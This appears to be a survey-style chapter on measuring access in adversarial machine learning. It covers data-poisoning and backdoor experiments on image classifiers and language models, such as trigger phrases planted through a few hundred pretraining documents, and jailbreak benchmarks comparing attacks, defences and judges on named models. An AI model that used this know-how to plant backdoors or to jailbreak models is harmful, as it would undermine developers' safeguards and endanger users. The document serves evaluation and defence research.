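Preparation is easy to overlook when measuring the effort an attack takes. Scionis and colleagues had to run their whole collection of attacks on 17 models before they could decide how to divide a budget of 4,000 passes, and they acknowledge that the budget doesn't cover this work. Surrogate models raise the same problem. In the experiment by Suya and colleagues, four surrogates saved the Square Attack an average of 2,200 queries per image, worth about $5.28 at the $2.40 per 1,000 that Ilyas and colleagues quoted. If the surrogates cost $500 to train, they would pay for themselves after 95 images, so someone who wants to fool the model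 only once would spend less by paying for the extra queries.

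## Experiments that vary access to training data

Reading training data helps an attacker build a surrogate model, and writing to it makes poisoning possible. An attacker can have one kind of access without the other. For example, anyone can download a public dataset without being able to change a developer's copy, and people can post comments on web pages that end up in a training set they will never see in full.

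### Reading the training data

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They gave the attacker 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training images and let it query the target for labels.

The attacker discarded the images' original labels, asked the defended model for new ones, and trained a surrogate on the answers. Next, the attacker made a slightly altered copy of every image, got labels for those too, and trained again. After four rounds, the attacker ran white-box attacks on the surrogate and sent the results to the target. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the attack that worked best against the undefended network:

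| Share of training data | Undefended | BUZz-8 | Odds | ECOC | Feature distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% | 75.8% | 41.4% | 45.1% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 61.1% | 28.1% | 41.6% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% | 58.8% | 22.9% | 39.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% | 57.8% | 22.9% | 39.7% |

BUZz-8 combines several networks and rejects an image if they disagree. Odds uses a statistical test to detect adversarial images, ECOC represents each label as a long codeword, and feature distillation compresses the image before it is classified.

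ECOC ranked second among the defences when the attacker had 1% of the training data. With 25% or more, it did worse than no defence. An evaluator who tested only the weakest attacker would have recommended ECOC over Odds, which was 35 points better against an attacker with all the data.

Mahmood and colleagues report how much each defence improves accuracy over the undefended network, which can be misleading. BUZz-8's gain grew from 20 to 66.7 points as the attacker got more data, even though the defence's accuracy fell. Feature distillation's gain rose from 0.7 to 13.8 points between the last two rows only because the undefended network became less accurate.

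Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with all the training data, whichever attack the researchers used. The exceptions, BUZz and Odds, both reject suspicious images, and the attacker left rejected images out of the surrogate's training set. Mahmood and colleagues say it is an open question whether an attacker could use the rejected images, so these two defences may be less robust than measured. Both also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, BUZz-8 by 17 points and Odds by 21.

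The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more training data, because the number of queries rose with it. The set of images doubles after each round, so by the published procedure an attacker who starts with 500 images needs labels for 4,000, and one who starts with all 50,000 needs labels for 400,000. In a separate test, the attacker had all the data with its original labels but couldn't make queries. The undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy, compared with 25.9% when the attacker could query. On Fashion-MNIST, the undefended network's accuracy fell from 47.5% to 13.5% as the attacker's share of the data rose from 1% to 25%, and was about 11% at larger shares.

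### Writing to the training data

A poisoner's access depends partly on who assigns the labels. In a *dirty-label* attack, the attacker changes an example's label as well as its content, for instance by adding a white square to pictures of cats and labelling them "dog". In a *clean-label* attack, the label stays correct, so the attacker can slip images into a dataset that somebody else will label. The changes must be too small for the labeller to notice, so the attacker is limited by ε, the maximum perturbation to each image, as well as by the number of images they can poison.

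Unlike a backdoor, a *triggerless* attack needs no trigger in the input at test time, but it usually affects only one image chosen in advance. In feature collision, for example, the attacker subtly changes a picture of a frog until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a particular picture of a plane. A model trained on the altered frog picture, correctly labelled, may then label that plane "frog".

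Researchers usually state the first budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, showed how little that percentage settles. They rebuilt the original tests of four clean-label attacks, with 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time:

| Attack | Poisoned images in original test | Original test | ResNet-18 as target | ε = 8/255 | Unseen type of network |
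|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 of 50,000 | 92% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 5 of 500 | 88% | 88% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 of 50,000 | 86% | 80% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 of 50,000 | 69% | 18% | 59% | 2% |

Two figures did not change because the original tests already met the condition. Convex polytope had been tested on ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor on an unseen type of network. Every other change in the table lowered the success rate, often drastically. Ordinary training practices could reduce it as much. When the developer used a standard optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped the images, the clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1%.

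Schwarzschild and colleagues also increased the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned. With 5 poisoned images in 500, convex polytope succeeded 100% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 6%. With 500 in 50,000, the ranking reversed, with success rates of 26% and 92% respectively. Each attack ran in its own original setup, but the attacks also responded differently to dataset size in a second experiment with a common setup.

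*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* proposed a standard benchmark with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, random target images and the same number of poisoned images for every attack. In one setting, the developer trains only the last layer of an existing network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. Bullseye Polytope, a newer triggerless attack, succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker had that network and 8.5% if the attacker had a different one, so the ability to alter training data was much less useful without access to the model. When the developer trained a whole network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2.3% of the time and Witches' Brew, another triggerless attack, 26%.

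Even a 1% poisoning budget may be more than a real attacker could control. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a 1,000-class dataset would control only 0.01% of the whole dataset.

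### BackdoorBench and its successors

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the grid design to backdoors in image classifiers. Their platform contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. In the main experiments, they tested 12 of the attacks against 16 of the defences, using four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. In all, they report 11,492 pairings of attack and defence.

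Some attackers can only alter the training data, while others control the whole training process and can adjust the trigger and the model's parameters together. Someone who trains a model and offers it for download could be in the second group. Ranking both groups' attacks in one list would be a mistake for the same reason as comparing white-box and black-box results, because the attackers have different access.

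In tests at several poisoning rates, attack success first rose with the rate and then fell sharply under four defences that retrain the model on a small clean sample. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits the clean examples less well, so retraining changes it more. In one case, the model classified 99% of the clean sample correctly at a 5% poisoning rate and 92% at a 10% rate. An attacker allowed to poison 10% of the data can still choose to poison only 5%, so more write access can't make the best attack weaker. An evaluator should therefore use the highest success rate found at any poisoning rate within the budget.

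Wu and colleagues combine a defence's benefit and its cost into one score:

(drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A rise in attack success or clean accuracy counts as a drop of zero. If a defence cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 83%, it scores (0.9 − 0.1 + 1)/2, or 0.9. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, which readers may mistake for a fairly good result if they expect the scale to start at zero. The score also weights a point of attack success and a point of accuracy equally, although the accuracy loss affects every user and triggers may be rare. Most defences scored lower on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes, than on the three smaller ones.

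Later work has found that narrow testing is still the norm. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The vast majority were tested only against dirty-label attacks, and hardly any against an attacker who knew about the defence. The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. Their results are good evidence that defences are fragile, but a poor basis for ranking them, because the researchers kept each defence's own assumptions about access instead of imposing one threat model.

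BackdoorLLM, published in 2025, is the closest successor to BackdoorBench for language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes it as covering attacks that poison data, alter parameters, steer the model's internal activations or target its chain of reasoning. An attacker with access only to the training data can use only data poisoning. The benchmark's results suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors.

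*PoisonForge* (2026) tests one kind of access and one budget. It fine-tunes 12 models on 1,000 harmless examples mixed with 10 poisoned ones, which total about 3,000 tokens (word fragments). It measures attack success, the model's usefulness and *spillover*, where the planted behaviour appears on tasks the attacker did not target. The fixed budget makes the 12 models comparable, but it can't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples (10) or their share of the data (1%).

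### A count or a percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of web text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones trained on more text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

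The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but in none with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeable gibberish, and every model trained with 250 or 500 documents finished above 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The same attack looks very different depending on how an evaluator states the budget:

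| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of it | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents in a 0.1% budget | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

The attack needs 250 documents for both models, so it seems to get 22 times easier with the larger model when measured as a percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. Under that assumption, poisoning the larger model takes almost 22 times as many documents, and the attack seems to get harder as models grow. For the larger model, 0.1% is also about 600 times what the attacker needed, so a defence that failed against that much poisoned data might still stop a realistic attack.

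The experiment supports calling the number "near-constant", but doesn't show that it is exactly constant. The threshold for each model lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it could more than double from the smallest model to the largest without the experiment detecting it. The results do rule out growth in proportion to the training set.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors planted in the first stage, but they did not test whether those backdoors would survive safety training.

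*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors through the later stages of training and found that attacks were less successful at low poisoning rates. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts after the final stage. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it fired on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

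The lowest of those rates, 0.0005%, is three times the share that was enough in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the two results are consistent. In any training set smaller than 84 billion tokens, 0.0005% is less than the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The backdoors also taught different behaviour, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples.

An attacker on the open web is limited by the number of pages they can reach. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training set. Getting 250 documents in would therefore require planting comments on about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013). Automated commenting makes this feasible, but it is far more work than planting 250 comments.

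A percentage can still be the right unit when the attacker wants to reduce a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this damage, measured by the rise in perplexity on clean text, as a function of the share of corrupted tokens. Such an attacker has to outweigh the clean data, whereas a backdoor has to work only when its trigger appears.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

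Clean data can be necessary for an attack to work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

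Extra training time does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero with all of it poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that when every training example contains both the number task and the name Michael, either could be the cue for German, and the model tends to learn the task as the cue. Clean lists contain the task without the name or German, so adding them leads the model to associate German with Michael instead. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

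Extra harmless data made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, perhaps partly because the researchers paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and ended in a refusal. The training data therefore always contained the contrast the model needed to learn the trigger. Neither a count nor a percentage fully describes a poisoning budget, so an evaluator should report both, along with how closely the clean data resembles the poisoned data.

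### What the defender can reach

Defenders differ in access as much as attackers do. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) separates defences that need the training data from those that need only a deployed model. Wu and colleagues list what each defence in BackdoorBench requires, and some of the combinations are:

| What the defender has | Examples | What the defence does |
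|---|---|---|
| Untrusted training data | ABL, DBD | Trains a model while trying not to learn the backdoor |
| Untrusted training data and a clean sample | Beatrix, SCAn | Looks for poisoned examples before training |
| Trained model and a clean sample | Fine-tuning, NAD | Retrains the model using clean examples |
| Trained model only | CLP | Removes neurons with suspicious weights |

A company that downloads a finished model can use only the defences in the last two rows, and only those in the last row if it has no data it trusts. A company that trains its own model can use CLP as well, by training first and removing neurons afterwards. If a defence in the first row beats CLP, the reason may be that its user had more access. The first and third rows can't be ranked against each other, because a clean sample and the poisoned data can't substitute for each other. Nearly 60% of the defences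 that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a finished model, and about a third work during training.

The size of the clean sample matters too. The fine-tuning defences in BackdoorBench receive 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images that the defender must know are clean. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) varied this amount. Its method performed almost equally well throughout, while another defence, MCL, lost accuracy on ordinary images when the clean share was 20% or more. Testing at a single share could have understated or overstated the difference between them.

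Access to one supplier's data may not be enough to check it. A defender who fine-tuned a model on the 5,000 number lists alone would see no German answers, and would not find the backdoor by reading them either. To find it, the defender would have to train a model on those lists together with the clean ones and then test the model with the name Michael.

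## Experiments on language models with matched access

An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a trained language model usually needs no access to its training data, because they can attack it through prompts. The first large benchmarks standardised many conditions of these attacks, but not the attacker's access to the model.

### Three earlier benchmarks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaks. Nobody had standardised the length of the model's answer, although changing it could shift the ASR by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, wrote a shared list of 510 harmful behaviours, trained a classifier to judge the answers, and ran 18 attacks on 33 models. They counted a clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack even if the result wouldn't work, so that a model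 wouldn't look safe just because it was incompetent. But they ranked white-box, black-box and transfer attacks together by average ASR, and tested only defences built into the model.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) fixes 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, the judge, the system prompts and the decoding settings. It does not fix the attack code, because a good attack may have to differ for each defence. Submitters label their attacks black-box, white-box or transfer and may use any settings, so the reported query counts are hard to compare. Against Llama-2, a gradient attack used 256,000 queries per request and an attack that reads token probabilities used 25, but the second figure leaves out the queries spent beforehand on a template and a starting text. To test defences, Chao and colleagues replayed prompts made against undefended models,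 as DEEPSEC had done with images. They acknowledge that this gives only a lower limit on the ASR.

The largest of the three, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested 49 models with 19 attacks and nine defences. Many attacks and defences use a second language model as a helper, which was Llama-3.1-8B in every case. Some of the 49 models are hosted, and outsiders can't compute their gradients, so any gradient attack on those models was a transfer attack.

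### A grid built from access levels

In their platform, PromptSecurity, Hong and colleagues write each experiment as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩, for model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge. The defence wraps the model, and the attack targets the two as one system. They treat results as comparable only if the settings match, including details such as an attack's helper model and query limit, a filter's threshold and the judge's instructions. To measure a defence, for example, an evaluator changes only D.

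Access decides which combinations exist, because white-box methods run only on open models. Hong and colleagues used six hosted models and five open ones:

| | Six hosted models (black-box) | Five open models (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack settings | 16 black-box + none = 17 | 16 black-box + 4 white-box + none = 21 |
| Defence settings | 5 black-box + none = 6 | 5 black-box + 4 white-box + none = 10 |
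| Combinations | 6 × 17 × 6 = 612 | 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,050 |

That makes 1,662 combinations, with 1,050 on open models and 612 on hosted models. Testing every possible combination would give 2,310, but the other 648 need internals that the hosted models don't expose. Of the combinations on open models, 510 use only black-box methods, and these are the ones to compare with the 612 on hosted models.

Every combination was tested on the same 100 harmful requests, which produced 166,200 answers. To choose the requests, Hong and colleagues tried 300 candidates on 29 models without any attack. They kept the 50 that drew harmful answers most often, to test defences, and the 50 that drew them least often, so that attacks had room to raise the rate. Because the sample comes from the two extremes, it suits comparisons between methods, but its success rates don't represent harmful requests in general.

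### Harmful answers gained and lost

Since the requests never change, Hong and colleagues could pair each answer under attack with the same model's answer to the plain request. An attack can turn a safe answer harmful, or a harmful answer safe. The table gives averages over the 16 black-box attacks, with no defence:

| Share of all requests | Hosted models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 10.3% | 36.0% |
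| Newly harmful under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Harmful answers lost under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answers under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The hosted models gave harmful answers to 10.3% of plain requests. Attacks added 20.4 percentage points and removed 4.2, which brought the rate to 26.5%. The attacks added harmful answers at nearly the same rate in the open models, but removed almost five times as many. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain requests, the most of any model, and to 24.8% on average under attack. An evaluator who saw only the results under attack would have ranked it the safest of the five open models.

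Hong and colleagues attribute many of the lost answers to failed tasks. Some attacks disguise a request as code, reversed text or a picture made of characters, which a small model may be unable to decode. Ministral-8B, for instance, returned nothing for two disguised requests that it had answered harmfully when asked plainly. Open models lost the most answers under attacks that disguise a request or split it into parts, and this held when the researchers left out individual attacks.

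Most of the fivefold gap, however, arises because the hosted models gave fewer harmful answers to begin with. They lost 4.2 out of 10.3, or about 41%, while the open models lost 20.3 out of 36.0, or about 56%. These losses also include ordinary refusals, which are what a developer wants. In one published example, Phi-4 complied with a plain request but explicitly refused the disguised version. Disguising harmless requests in the same way would show how often a model can't decode them.

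The same adjustment makes the two groups look less alike in their newly harmful answers. These were about 23% of the requests that the hosted models had first handled safely, and 33% for the open models. Neither calculation is perfect, because each model handled a different set of requests safely.

Averages over attacks can also hide a model's weakness to a particular attack. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests on average, but to 41.8% under a black-box attack that uses a helper model to search for a working prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 11.0%, but reached 68.0% under an attack that turns the request into an encoded programming task.

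### Paired samples and what the intervals cover

Testing every attack on the same requests makes comparisons more precise. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, and attack B succeeds on 30 of those 40 and no others. The attacks differ on only ten requests, and the standard error of the 10-point gap is 3 points. If each attack had faced its own random sample of 100 requests, the standard error would be about 6.7 points.

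Hong and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference using the same draw for every model and method. They repeat this 10,000 times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Resampling whole requests is safer than treating every answer as independent, because an easy request can raise the success rate in hundreds of combinations at once.

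For newly harmful answers, the difference between hosted and open models is −0.8 points (interval −2.8 to 1.3). Treating the answers as independent would have given a narrower margin of about 1.2 points either way. For lost answers, the difference is −16.2 points (interval −18.9 to −13.4).

These intervals account for variation in the choice of requests but not in the choice of models. The rate of newly harmful answers ranged from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 36.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Removing GPT-5.2 changes the difference between the groups from −0.8 to +2.4 points, and removing DeepSeek-V3 instead changes it to −4.1. Both figures fall outside the interval, so the finding that the two groups are nearly equal depends heavily on which six hosted models were tested.

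The intervals also leave out variation between runs, because Hong and colleagues ran each combination only once in the main experiment. When they repeated the search attack three times on two open models, it succeeded on an average of 93.7% of requests against Qwen3-8B and on 100% every time against Llama-3.1-8B. In the main experiment, it succeeded more often against Qwen3-8B (97%) than against Llama-3.1-8B (90%). The difference between 100% in all three repeats and 90% on the same requests in the main experiment suggests that something other than chance differed between the two sets of runs.

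### What white-box access added

The open models allow a fairer test of access, because both kinds of attack ran on the same models:

| Open model | Plain requests | Strongest of 16 black-box attacks | Strongest of 4 white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52.0% | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Phi-4 | 18.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
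| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 97.0% | 78.0% |

White-box attacks did best on four of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, they scored 19 points lower than a black-box attack. A white-box attacker could also have run that attack, so the white-box result understates what such an attacker could achieve by at least 19 points. The best attack on the other four models fills the prompt with worked examples and uses the model's logits to choose its wording. Under the platform's definitions, this may be closer to grey-box access.

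The weakest of the four white-box attacks uses gradients to build a string of tokens to add to the request. It succeeded on 8.2% of requests, while 36.0% got harmful answers without any attack. A small search budget may explain the low rate. Hong and colleagues list 500 steps with a batch size of 1, while Chao and colleagues ran the same attack for 500 steps with a batch size of 512. If the setting means the same in both studies, PromptSecurity's version tried one candidate change per step instead of 512. The 8.2% would then reflect the very small search rather than the usefulness of gradients.

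### The helper model as part of the attack

Hong and colleagues usually gave attacks the same helper, GPT-4o-mini, much as Shen and colleagues had used Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested how much this choice matters. One black-box attack asks its helper to rewrite the request as a description of a character, and they ran it against Qwen3-8B with four different helpers:

| Helper | ASR | Helper refused to write the prompt |
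|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% |

Changing only the helper model changed the attack success rate (ASR) by 34 percentage points. Vicuna-13B, an older open model with little refusal training, was the most effective helper, so the most capable model isn't always the most useful one. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, and an attacker who tried all four would have succeeded on 88% of requests.

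A shared helper model removes one difference between attacks, but it can favour some over others, because attacks that need no helper are unaffected when GPT-4o-mini refuses to cooperate. The fairest comparison might give every attack the same choice of helpers and the same budget for trying them.

The differences between types of attack are small compared with a 34-point swing. Against defended hosted models, attacks that disguise the request led the other types by 2.3 points, but trailed them by 1.7 points when Hong and colleagues left out a single attack.

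### Defences that make some answers worse

Hong and colleagues ran each attack against the defended model, so an attack that searches for a prompt could respond to the defence. They did not design attacks to defeat particular defences. These are six of the nine defences they tested, each on its own:

| Defence | Models | Harmful answers without it | Harmful answers with it | Safe answers it turned harmful | Change in multiple-choice accuracy |
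|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hosted | 26.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | −60.6 points |
| Back-translation | Hosted | 26.5% | 4.6% | 1.1% | −78.5 points |
| SmoothLLM | Hosted | 26.5% | 22.8% | 6.7% | −2.8 points |
| PrimeGuard | Open | 37.9% | 6.9% | 2.4% | −4.0 points |
| GradSafe | Open | 38.3% | 36.8% | 9.5% | −3.0 points |
| RPO | Open | 37.9% | 41.2% | 17.7% | −1.8 points |

The output filter has the lowest ASR in the table, but it comes close to disabling the model. It checks answers against a list of banned words and also replaces any answer in which it finds no refusal phrase, so by default it can block a harmless answer that contains no banned words. The platform's input filter has the same rule. Hosted models answered 89.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without a defence and 28.6% with the output filter.

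Back-translation infers a new prompt from the model's answer and uses it to judge or replace the original. It lowered accuracy even more but raised the refusal rate on those questions by only 5.3 points, so an evaluator who only counted refusals would have missed nearly all of its side effects.

PrimeGuard, which assesses the risk of a request and handles it accordingly, gives the best balance in the table. It lowers performance more on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice tests, and open models using it followed 9.9 percentage points fewer of their instructions. Multiple-choice tests also understated the loss from SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of the prompt. On open models, it raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but cut the share of instructions followed by 13.9 points.

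RPO adds an optimised safety text to the prompt. It turned 17.7% of answers from safe to harmful and about 14.5% from harmful to safe, a net rise of 3.2 percentage points in harmful answers. Part of this could be chance, because the search attacks were run again on the defended model and may have found different prompts. But RPO also turned 19.5% of answers harmful when there was no attack.

GradSafe also turned safe answers harmful for 6.6% of plain requests. This is odd because a detector blocks some prompts and passes the rest unchanged, and the open models' decoding was deterministic. Noise in the judging is an unlikely cause, because a perplexity filter that let most answers through had a rate of only 0.2%. The software may have run the model differently with and without GradSafe, in which case the 6.6% is due to the implementation rather than the method.

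### How the judge changes the result

Most of these figures come from one judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which sees only the answer and decides whether it is harmful. Hong and colleagues also used the HarmBench classifier, which compares the answer with a description of the harmful behaviour, and a rule that looks for refusal phrases. For RPO, the three judges disagree about whether the defence helps:

| Judge | Change in harmful answers with RPO | 95% interval |
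|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, answer only | 3.2 points more | 2.1 to 4.3 more |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.8 points fewer | 2.3 fewer to 0.7 more |
| Refusal phrases | 2.0 points fewer | 0.7 to 3.5 fewer |

Two of these intervals exclude zero, one lying above it and the other below. A bootstrap over requests can't reveal this kind of error because every resample uses the same judge.

A judge's input can matter even more. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the saved answers from the helper experiment, once with the original request as the behaviour and once with the full attack prompt. With GPT-5.2 as the helper, the classifier marked 6.2% of the answers harmful when given the original request and 92.8% when given the attack prompt. The judge that saw only the answers marked 43.3%. Across the four helpers, the classifier's two rates differed by 71 to 87 percentage points.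 The classifier may miss answers to a disguised request when it is given only the original, and may react to harmful wording in the attack prompt instead of the answer when it is given the full prompt. The study has no human labels to show which figure is closest.

Chao and colleagues compared judges with people on 300 prompts and answers. Their chosen judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the human majority 90.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the HarmBench classifier and 56.0% for a rule that checks for refusals. Shen and colleagues found that such a rule agreed with language-model judges only slightly more than chance. Its kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.071 and 0.126.

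Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge as an often very imperfect stand-in for the success criteria that the evaluator really cares about. The error rates that Chao and colleagues measured make it possible to estimate the effect on a comparison. If p is the true share of harmful answers, the measured ASR is

p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate.

Suppose a defence cuts the true share from 50% to 10%. The refusal rule, with false negatives at 9.1% and false positives at 64.2%, would record a fall from about 78% to 67%. Llama-3-70B, with rates of 5.5% and 11.6%, would record a fall from about 53% to 20%. The 40-point improvement would therefore look like 11 points under the refusal rule and 33 under Llama-3-70B. The real distortion could differ, since a judge's error rates depend on the answers it classifies, and a defence or a new attack changes those answers.

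### Access or model?

The comparison between hosted and open models can't isolate the effect of access, because no model is in both groups. The hosted models differ from the open ones in size, safety training and the hosting company's safeguards. Hong and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences between the groups to access. To test access alone, an evaluator could use a single open model, giving some attacks only the text it returns and others its parameters.

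Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They ran a black-box, a grey-box and a white-box attack on the same seven open models. Because they used only one attack at each level of access, any difference in results between levels could equally be due to the choice of attack.

They studied a different setting, the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. They first created the attack prompts with the default system prompt, then reused them unchanged with five others that gave the model a personality, such as being conscientious or outgoing. None of the five dealt with safety, and none led to harmful answers without an attack. Yet the grey-box attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% with the conscientious personality. Under the white-box attack, one of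 the personalities lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. For 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality raised the rate above the default. Some small rises are to be expected when the default is compared with the highest of five results, but not a rise of 56 points. Tests that differ only in their system prompts may therefore not be comparable.

PromptSecurity records the date with every answer, so readers know when a measurement of a hosted model was true, but they can't repeat it after the company changes the model. Using an open model on fixed hardware and software avoids this problem.

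PromptSecurity's experiments also cover only single-turn interactions. A search attack may send many queries, but each one starts a new conversation, so the experiments don't test how a model responds to an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over several messages. No attacker in the experiments changed a model's parameters, although anyone who has downloaded an open model can do so.

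## Experiments on defences placed at several stages

PromptSecurity's experiments tested each defence on its own, but companies that deploy language models usually combine several, such as one filter on the prompt and another on the answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, by Jiale Luo and Eric Han, tests combinations. It divides the path from training to answer into six stages, and what a defender needs differs at each:

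| Stage | What the defence does | What the defender needs | What can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Cleans the data or teaches refusals | The parameters and enough computation to retrain | Examples, amount of training |
| Input guard | Blocks harmful prompts | The prompt | Guard model, threshold |
| Input modification | Rewrites the prompt or adds safety text | Control of what reaches the model | Wording, order of changes |
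| Inference | Reads gradients or activations, or steers the choice of words | The model's internals as it runs | What to read, threshold |
| Output refinement | Has a second model revise the answer | The answer and the second model | Instructions to the second model |
| Output guard | Blocks harmful answers | The prompt and the answer | Guard model, threshold |

A company that rents a hosted model can't retrain it freely or read its activations, so it can place defences at only four stages. Luo and Han tested three of them: input guards, input modification and output guards.

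A guard with a strict threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this by setting every classifier to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of chatbot conversations. But the rate may differ on other prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) to block 1% of ordinary instructions, and it blocked 26% of harmless prompts on the same topics as a set of harmful ones.

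The order of defences that change the prompt affects how well they work. Luo and Han tested one defence that adds ten examples of refusals and another that adds a reminder to answer responsibly. Using both cut attack success by 30.5% when the examples were applied first and by 21.9% when the reminder was applied first. Their system rejects a request if any guard flags it, so the order of guards that read the same text affects only time and cost.

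Guards at different stages can also compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, an output classifier stops many common jailbreaks, and an input classifier screens for prompts designed to get around the output classifier.

### Counting success within a fixed budget

Many attacks come in several variants, such as different wordings or suffixes, and an evaluator can try each one more than once. Luo and Han limit the total number of tries per request and count a request as lost if any try succeeds:

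ASR@max_q = (1/|D|) · Σ_d max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})

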